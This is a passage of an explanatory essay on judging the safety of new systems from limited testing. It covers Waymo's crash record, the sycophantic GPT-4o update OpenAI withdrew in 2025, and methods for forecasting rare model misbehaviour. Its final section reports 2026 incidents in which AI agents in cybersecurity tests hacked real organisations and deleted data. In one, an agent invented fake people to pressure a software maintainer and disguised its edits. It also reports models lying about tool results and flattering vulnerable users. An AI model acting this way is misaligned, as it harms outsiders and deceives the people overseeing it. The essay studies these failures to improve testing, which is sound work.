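The other adjustment gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. This is reasonable, since busy streets are more dangerous for everyone, but the total depends heavily on the accuracy of San Francisco's human benchmark. That benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so San Francisco accounts for over half of the crashes expected of human drivers but only 30% of Waymo's miles.

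The safety gain also varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. It found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than people. In the 2026 data, the smallest significant reduction in injury crashes is 48%, for rear-end collisions. A careful driver has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car ahead.

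Independent work is valuable here because a company measuring its own product invites some suspicion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

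The institute's overall reduction of 68% is smaller than Waymo's, partly because it includes many crashes that hurt nobody. It found an 81% reduction in injury crashes alone, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Its results varied more by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had little data.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers, which avoids the need for mileage data. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human ones. The results cover every company that reports, and they point in the same direction as Waymo's. But the mix of crashes doesn't show how often a car crashes, so the evidence on rates still comes from Waymo alone.

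### Whether the miles say anything about deaths

Waymo's total at the end of June 2026 was less than four million miles short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The company was driving more than four million miles a week in the spring, according to EVWire (2026), so it must have passed 275 million within days. Waymo still doesn't claim to have shown a lower death rate, and says it has too few miles to reach statistical significance in the places where it drives.

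The 275 million miles figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another car then hit and killed him. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's mistake. Counting these two deaths would raise the requirement to about 578 million miles.

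The national death rate is also the wrong comparison. It includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published record covers city streets. Waymo itself advises against using a national average.

There is good indirect evidence about deaths, though. Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The cars also don't speed, and they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. It would be surprising if they killed more people than human drivers do, but how many fewer they kill is still unknown.

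### Tesla's billions of miles

Tesla instead trains its software on driving data from its customers' cars. The customers use a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and navigates while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. In January 2026 Musk, who also runs Tesla, wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail" of complexity. Ten years earlier, he had expected regulators around the world to want about six billion miles before they approved self-driving cars.

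The 2016 figure was about evidence for regulators, while the 2026 figure is about training data. A mile can serve either purpose, but more training data doesn't by itself show that the software is safe. If a fleet drove 10 billion miles with nobody at the wheel, and people died at the same rate as with human drivers, there would be about 109 deaths, enough to measure the rate to within 19%. Tesla's customers had driven roughly seven billion miles with the system by early 2026, but a human supervised almost all of those miles.

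A supervised mile without a crash is evidence about the car and its owner together. If the software alone would crash once every 100,000 miles, and owners prevent 99 of every 100 of those crashes, the pair will crash once every ten million miles. That record looks excellent, but without the owner the crash rate would be a hundred times higher. To learn about the software alone, someone has to study each time the owner took over and work out what would have happened otherwise.

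Trained operators rode in Waymo's cars for the 6.1 million miles covered by *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). When an operator took over, engineers simulated what the car would have done if left alone, and the report counts the simulated collisions along with the real ones. Tesla has published crash rates for its supervised cars, but outsiders can't turn those into a rate for driving without supervision.

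Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started giving some rides without one. The miles from those rides are the relevant evidence, but the IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reported the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### How developers limit the harm

Developers work up in stages to putting an empty car on a busy street. Each stage exposes the software to more realistic conditions and usually keeps some form of containment in place.

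Developers test in simulation first, where nobody can be hurt. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, and developers can simulate thousands of variations on a known danger. But simulated pedestrians behave only as their programming or data allows.

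On a closed course, engineers use real cars, real sensors and staff who play the other road users. Waymo has used a former air force base in California for this. Staff can step out from behind a parked van as often as necessary, and bad weather or a dirty sensor affects the car as it would in traffic. The surprises are still limited to those somebody thought to stage.

The next stage puts the car in traffic with a safety driver. This containment depends on the driver watching a machine that almost never needs help, which people are bad at doing. The IIHS warns about the same problem in ordinary cars with partial automation. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

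When developers remove the driver, they limit where the car may go. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. A small area caps the number of people at risk and lets engineers learn its roads in detail, but it also limits what they can conclude from the record. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, so even 271 million miles are little help in predicting how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

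### When an update changes the driver

The rule of three assumes that the same car keeps driving in the same way. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini wrote that Kalra and Paddock's inference holds if neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo regularly changes its software and has also changed its vehicles and sensors, and strictly speaking, each change restarts the count of miles.

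Although most updates are improvements, a good record can't simply carry over to the updated software, as Littlewood and Strigini explained in 1993. Most models of how software improves during testing assume that every fix works, or that any setbacks average out over time. But a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

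Waymo answers that its public record and its release decisions serve different purposes. It pools the miles from all versions to measure the service's overall effect, much as researchers combine different makers' versions of automatic braking. Recent versions account for most of the data anyway, because Waymo drove 79% of its miles after January 2025. Before releasing a new version, Waymo checks it against set criteria and assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for the road. It then uses the crash record to check whether earlier release decisions turned out well.

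This is a sensible answer, but it shifts the claim from the car to how the company works. Littlewood and Strigini also considered that kind of evidence, using the same calculation that gave Falcon Heavy's fifteenth flight a 15/16 chance of success. The next update would have a 98% chance of being good after fifty good ones in a row. A 2% chance of something seriously wrong is uncomfortable for an update that goes to thousands of cars at once, so most of the reassurance has to come from tests on the new version.

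Miles driven after a release can reveal an increase in common crashes much sooner than an increase in rare ones. Suppose a version runs for four weeks and covers 16 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes. If the update doubled that rate, the company would probably notice within the month. Serious crashes are so rare that Waymo would expect only 0.18 of them over the same distance. Even if the update made them ten times more likely, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none.

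Waymo therefore also tracks minor collisions, which are common enough to reveal a change sooner. In 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. These collisions give early warning of clumsy driving, but they are less useful for detecting faults that matter only at high speed or rarely lead to contact.

### The school buses

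Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo going around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing. The school district checked the footage and found 19 cases involving Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded more cases afterwards. In December the company issued a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which meant a software update and a formal record with the regulator. Waymo cars were still passing buses illegally in January 2026, and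 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry.

Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but nobody reported an injury, so the problem did not appear in the crash record. The company still truthfully reported over 90% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. Crash counts reveal dangerous behaviour only after it causes a crash, and children are usually careful or lucky enough to avoid one. The school district found the fault quickly because it was measuring the behaviour itself.

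School buses are common, and Waymo could have parked one on a closed course and driven past it from every angle, with the lights coming on at different moments. The public record doesn't show how much of this testing the company had done. Either way, the failure of the first correction is more worrying than the original mistake, because a correction to trained behaviour may work in the recorded cases and fail in a slightly different one.

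The fault was also present across the fleet, because thousands of Waymo cars run the same software. A mistake by one car is likely to be repeated by any other that meets the same situation. When a human driver passes a bus, the fault is limited to that person, and a fine may stop them from doing it again. The confidence intervals assume that events are independent. Shared software weakens that assumption, and the intervals can't account for a change in the road or the software that makes many cars fail together.

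### People who never agreed to the trial

Unlike a driverless taxi's passengers, a cyclist in the next lane hasn't chosen to accept its risks. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that improving average safety isn't enough if the technology shifts risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. Local governments can't always refuse on their behalf. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. The city's fire department had logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

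Less than two months later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up on the taxi business. Cruise had gone through much the same stages as Waymo, so those stages don't guarantee a safe result.

One objection to testing driverless cars on public roads is that pedestrians never agreed to it. The usual reply is that they never agreed to human drivers either. Waymo's record shows 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, so a person crossing the street is safer if the approaching car is a Waymo. This record is a good argument for letting Waymo continue, but it could not have justified the first million miles, because it didn't exist yet. The consent objection is strongest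 at the beginning of a trial, when the developer knows least, and that is also when keeping the cars to a small area and using safety drivers are most useful.

Delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the people who would have been saved. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) pointed out that the cars might improve faster, and so save more lives overall, if companies deployed them before they were as good as the average driver. It also warned that public anger after a crash could stop the industry. Waymo cites later RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

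The harm from a delay depends on how many miles the cars would have driven. In the spring of 2026, Waymo estimated that its service was preventing about one serious crash every eight days. Closing it for a year would mean about 45 more serious crashes, if the benchmark for human drivers is right. The much larger safety benefits in RAND's modelling depend on driverless cars spreading across the country and staying safe on freeways and in snow. Waymo has not yet published a comparison with human drivers for freeways or snow.

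## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a model that passed its tests and was withdrawn

Waymo's software updates go to a few thousand cars, while an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. The new version had done well in the company's tests, but four days later OpenAI started withdrawing it because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

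OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, a short one titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software engineer Simon Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down. Most of what outsiders know about the training and testing comes from these two posts, which include no test scores.

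### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated that model for release.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training program scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

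The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training program scores each answer as

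R = wp + (1 − w)u,

where p is the score from the primary signal, u is the score from user feedback, and w is the weight on the primary signal. A frank answer gets p = 0.8 and u = 0.5. A flattering one gets p = 0.6 and u = 0.9. If w is 0.8, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w falls to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training repeats such comparisons over a great many answers, so a modest change in the weights can alter the model's whole manner. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

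This resembles the rocket parts that pass alone and fail together, except that OpenAI could test the complete, combined model before release, and did.

### What the checks measured

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaves | Some worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
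| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and deliberate attempts to find weaknesses | OpenAI reserves these for frontier models and risky new products, and does not say whether it ran them here |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | The users seemed to like it |

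None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its release process. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

The omission is odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The requirement was sound, unlike those in the aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, but OpenAI had no release test to verify that the model met it. Someone could have found the gap without talking to the model, by going through the Model Spec line by line and checking which test covered each line.

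The A/B test, which gave the new version to some users, was weaker evidence than it looked. It tracked, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just used the same kind of rating to train the model. If people tend to reward flattery, the training will make the model more flattering, and users in the test will then rate it highly. The training and the test shared the same flaw, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did.

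The only warning came from the expert testers, who felt that something was off but had not specifically reported sycophancy. Such a vague concern is hard to act on. Testers may feel the same about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against good results from everything else, and it released the update because users had liked it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

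But OpenAI could have delayed the decision. It could have asked the testers for the replies that bothered them, worked out what those replies had in common, and measured how often the new and old models gave replies like these. That might have taken days, and the change to ChatGPT's personality wasn't urgent.

### Four days in use

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the early results over the weekend. It said the new model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

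One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy. It replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply.

The harm the update did is harder to estimate. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites Rolling Stone's interviews about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that such cases had been appearing for some time before April. The post argues that the update made the problem much worse, but acknowledges that nobody knows how common such cases are.

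By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the flattery without retraining the model. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable.

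OpenAI then changed its release process. It added sycophancy tests and said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a release. This would apply even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

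The promise to block releases on qualitative evidence is the most important of these, but outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI keeps it. A company can publish the scores from a new test, whereas the public usually learns that managers overruled a tester only if the release goes wrong.

### Too rare to see, or never measured

Tests before release can miss a behaviour simply because it is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, and its developer tests it with 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

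1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If people then have 100 million conversations with the model every day, the behaviour will appear in about 100 of them. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million test conversations for a 95% chance of the behaviour appearing at least once. A person or program would also have to recognise it.

Sycophancy in the April update, by contrast, was common enough for users to notice over a weekend. OpenAI hasn't published a rate, but if only one reply in 20 had been plainly sycophantic, a random sample of 100 replies would have had a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. A larger test would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't counting sycophantic replies.

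D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models with equal test scores could behave differently once people used them. They called this underspecification, in which the training data and the test leave several solutions open and the developer gets one without knowing which.

If users in a test always state a correct opinion before asking a question, a model that just agrees with them will get full marks, and so will a model that works out the answer. The two will give different answers only when the user is wrong, so a developer has to suspect the problem before knowing to add questions with mistaken users.

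How people use a model changes too. OpenAI wrote that many more people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. An agreeable tone does little damage when someone wants help with a spreadsheet, but it matters much more when they are deciding whether to leave a job or a marriage.

### Forecasting from the worst test questions

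Researchers have since tried to learn more from tests of limited size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A model may refuse a request for instructions to make a poison gas 999 times and answer it once. Testers who ask once will probably record a pass, although the request has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the bad answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability.

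If users ask n questions with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if no single question is especially dangerous. But much of the risk often comes from the few worst questions, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst one will be as the number of questions grows. They convert each probability to a score,

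ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that these scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a one in a million chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Written as a power of ten, the chance has gone from −6 to −4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst question in 10,000 would then have a 0.2% chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance. A developer could forecast that a model will eventually give dangerous instructions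 without having seen it do so.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Some other forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale across all settings was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

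Even with an error of a factor of ten, a developer may be able to tell from the forecast whether to expect one dangerous answer a year or thousands. The larger problem is that the researchers never checked a forecast for more than a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, and chatbots answer billions.

The method also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, so that the worst questions in use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. But a person trying to get round a model's safeguards will study its refusals and try something new. If a model misbehaved only on seeing a particular phrase, and no test question came close to that phrase, the fitted line would not predict it. Forecasters also have to choose in advance which behaviour to measure. The method would not have helped with the GPT-4o update unless somebody had first decided to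 measure sycophancy, and in that case an ordinary count would have been enough.

### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also make test questions more like real ones. In the system card for GPT-5, its August 2025 model, OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard tests for forbidden content, so it could learn little from them about whether a new model was safer. It introduced harder tests with conversations representative of real use. That October it added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. It built these around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates did not represent average use. Developers can use such tests to compare models, but not to predict directly how often something will go wrong.

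In December 2025, OpenAI researchers first published a method for predicting those rates, and they developed it much further the next year. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

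The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the real results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. These are some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
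|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Pretending to search while using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by a median factor of 1.5. In one case, the rate at which the model lied about its tools tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times out of 13, compared with seven for OpenAI's older tests based on difficult prompts.

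Yet for GPT-5.4, the method did not beat the simple forecast that the new model would behave like the last one. Overall, it was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on behaviours whose rates had changed a lot, where it was more accurate for eight out of 11. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell beforehand which behaviours will change a lot.

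The emotional reliance forecast is the most relevant to the events of April 2025. The replay forecast a rate slightly below the previous model's, but the real rate was three times the forecast. One possible explanation is that this kind of behaviour builds up over several exchanges, while the replay tests only one new reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, so this explanation may be wrong.

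They traced most of their largest errors to a more mundane cause, a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind the public service. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results should have matched the real ones, but for some behaviours they didn't. This difference was the main reason the calculator forecast was 21 times too low. With a perfect imitation of the service, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The J-2 engine's test stand had misled Rocketdyne in a similar way.

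Replaying conversations could probably have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update, since ordinary chats would have drawn out its flattery. But plain sycophancy is not one of the 20 behaviours that OpenAI tracks with this method, so the company would have had to rely on an automated search of the replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that for GPT-5.4 this search should have found any new type of misalignment occurring in more than about three replies per 100,000. However, they assume that the search never misses a type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only positive evidence for this assumption is that the search found the calculator trick in a retrospective test on an earlier model. In April 2025, OpenAI's staff had plenty of sycophantic replies in front of them but did not identify the problem.

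OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. Even with the same model, the rates of some misbehaviours varied considerably from week to week, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the service.

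Replay is harder still for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or using websites. An unreleased agent working on live systems could cause the damage its developers want to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session and a copy of the code, among other aids, the simulated sessions were hard to tell from real ones. A model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids. This is promising, but the sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, who may use agents differently from the public.

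Outside researchers have no access to private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made forecasts from about 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly accurate for such old data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents than for the rest.

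### Should developers learn from release?

OpenAI concluded from the episode that its tests "won't catch everything". It wrote that for subtle problems such as a change of tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". This is the argument for iterative deployment, releasing a series of versions and using what happens with each to improve the next.

The April update gives the argument some support. OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy, and a weekend of public use revealed it. The company could then withdraw the update and write a sycophancy test for the next one. Releases also supply material for better tests, because developers can only replay conversations that people have already had. A company that kept its models private for years would have little idea how people might use them.

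However, OpenAI limits its argument for learning from release to subtle or emerging problems, which it expects to be able to fix quickly. For severe risks that it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons, it says it tests extensively before launch.

One objection is that users are harmed while the company learns. The people who got bad advice that weekend had not agreed to test a new personality, and OpenAI had not told them about it. People make the same objection to driverless cars, but Waymo started with a few streets in one city, whereas OpenAI went from a small A/B test to the full rollout in about a day. OpenAI could have learned much the same from a slower release to far fewer people, if it had measured more than whether they were pleased.

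Releasing a model is also a poor way to find harm that users don't notice or don't mind. The sycophancy was caught because it was so blatant that people mocked it or complained. Users in the A/B test had liked the model, and a slightly milder version might have kept its good ratings for months while people made worse decisions or grew more dependent on the chatbot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap". It concludes that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Tests differ from real conditions and fail to capture new uses, and models have become better at detecting when they are being tested. The report adds that reliable testing has become harder since its first edition in January 2025.

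Both supporters and critics of iterative deployment can use this finding. If tests predict so little, a developer has to release a model to learn how it behaves, but also knows less about how bad the first surprise might be. Which of these points should carry more weight depends mostly on whether the developer would notice the harm quickly and could undo it. OpenAI could largely do both with a flattering chatbot. A good record with chatbots offers little reassurance about the failures some people fear from more capable AI, which nobody could undo.

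### When a developer can't take a model back

OpenAI could withdraw the update because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and users never have a copy of the model. OpenAI had also kept the previous version, so it could switch everyone back within about a day. It couldn't undo the conversations people had already had, or anything they had done as a result.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. This especially benefits researchers and companies that can't afford to train their own models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. People can also remove the model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring its use.

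If OpenAI had published the April version in this way, it could have posted a corrected model and asked people to switch. Some would have switched, but others would have kept the old one out of habit or because they liked being flattered. OpenAI would also have been less likely to notice the problem, because the ratings and usage data it watched that weekend come from running the service itself.

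A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own service. A few months of public use would probably expose a fault as common as GPT-4o's sycophancy while the developer could still correct it, but would reveal much less about what people will do with the model after they remove its safeguards.

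## AI agents whose tests reached real systems, 2026

The GPT-4o update harmed people who were using a finished product. In 2026, AI agents that were still being tested attacked strangers' computers.

Engineers clamp a rocket to a stand for ground tests, and it almost never breaks loose, although a Chinese first stage did in June 2024 and crashed into nearby hills. A rocket also can't recognise that it is being tested, whereas a language model may write in its reasoning that it is probably in a test and then act on that conclusion. It is hard to keep an AI test both contained and convincing, because testers usually make a test safe by making it artificial, which also makes it easier to recognise.

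### What the agents were told and what they did

Testers often measure hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise. They build a network for a fictional company, hide a piece of data in it and ask the agent to retrieve it. They also switch off the filters that block hacking in public versions of a model, to find out the most it can do.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. It found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Its fuller account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic reports that in all four cases Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration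 in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it, almost without question, as part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

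An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. It broke into outsiders' accounts, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

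The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of accident. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

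UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

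AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. Those runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic called the behaviour towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic had found no attempt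 to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

### Replaying the incidents

Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that everything it encountered was part of a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described its July cases as closer to operational failures. By September the company had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

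Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments that rocket investigators can't do. A developer can restart a model from any point before a failure, change one thing and see what happens. Anthropic cut the Mythos 5 transcript at chosen points, altered the evidence and let the model continue while another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. The model was therefore able to recognise the signs, but during the incident it had clearly read the evidence that way only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

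Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. Anthropic added this evidence shortly before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence. When told outright that it had reached a live system on the public internet, the model did not publish the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

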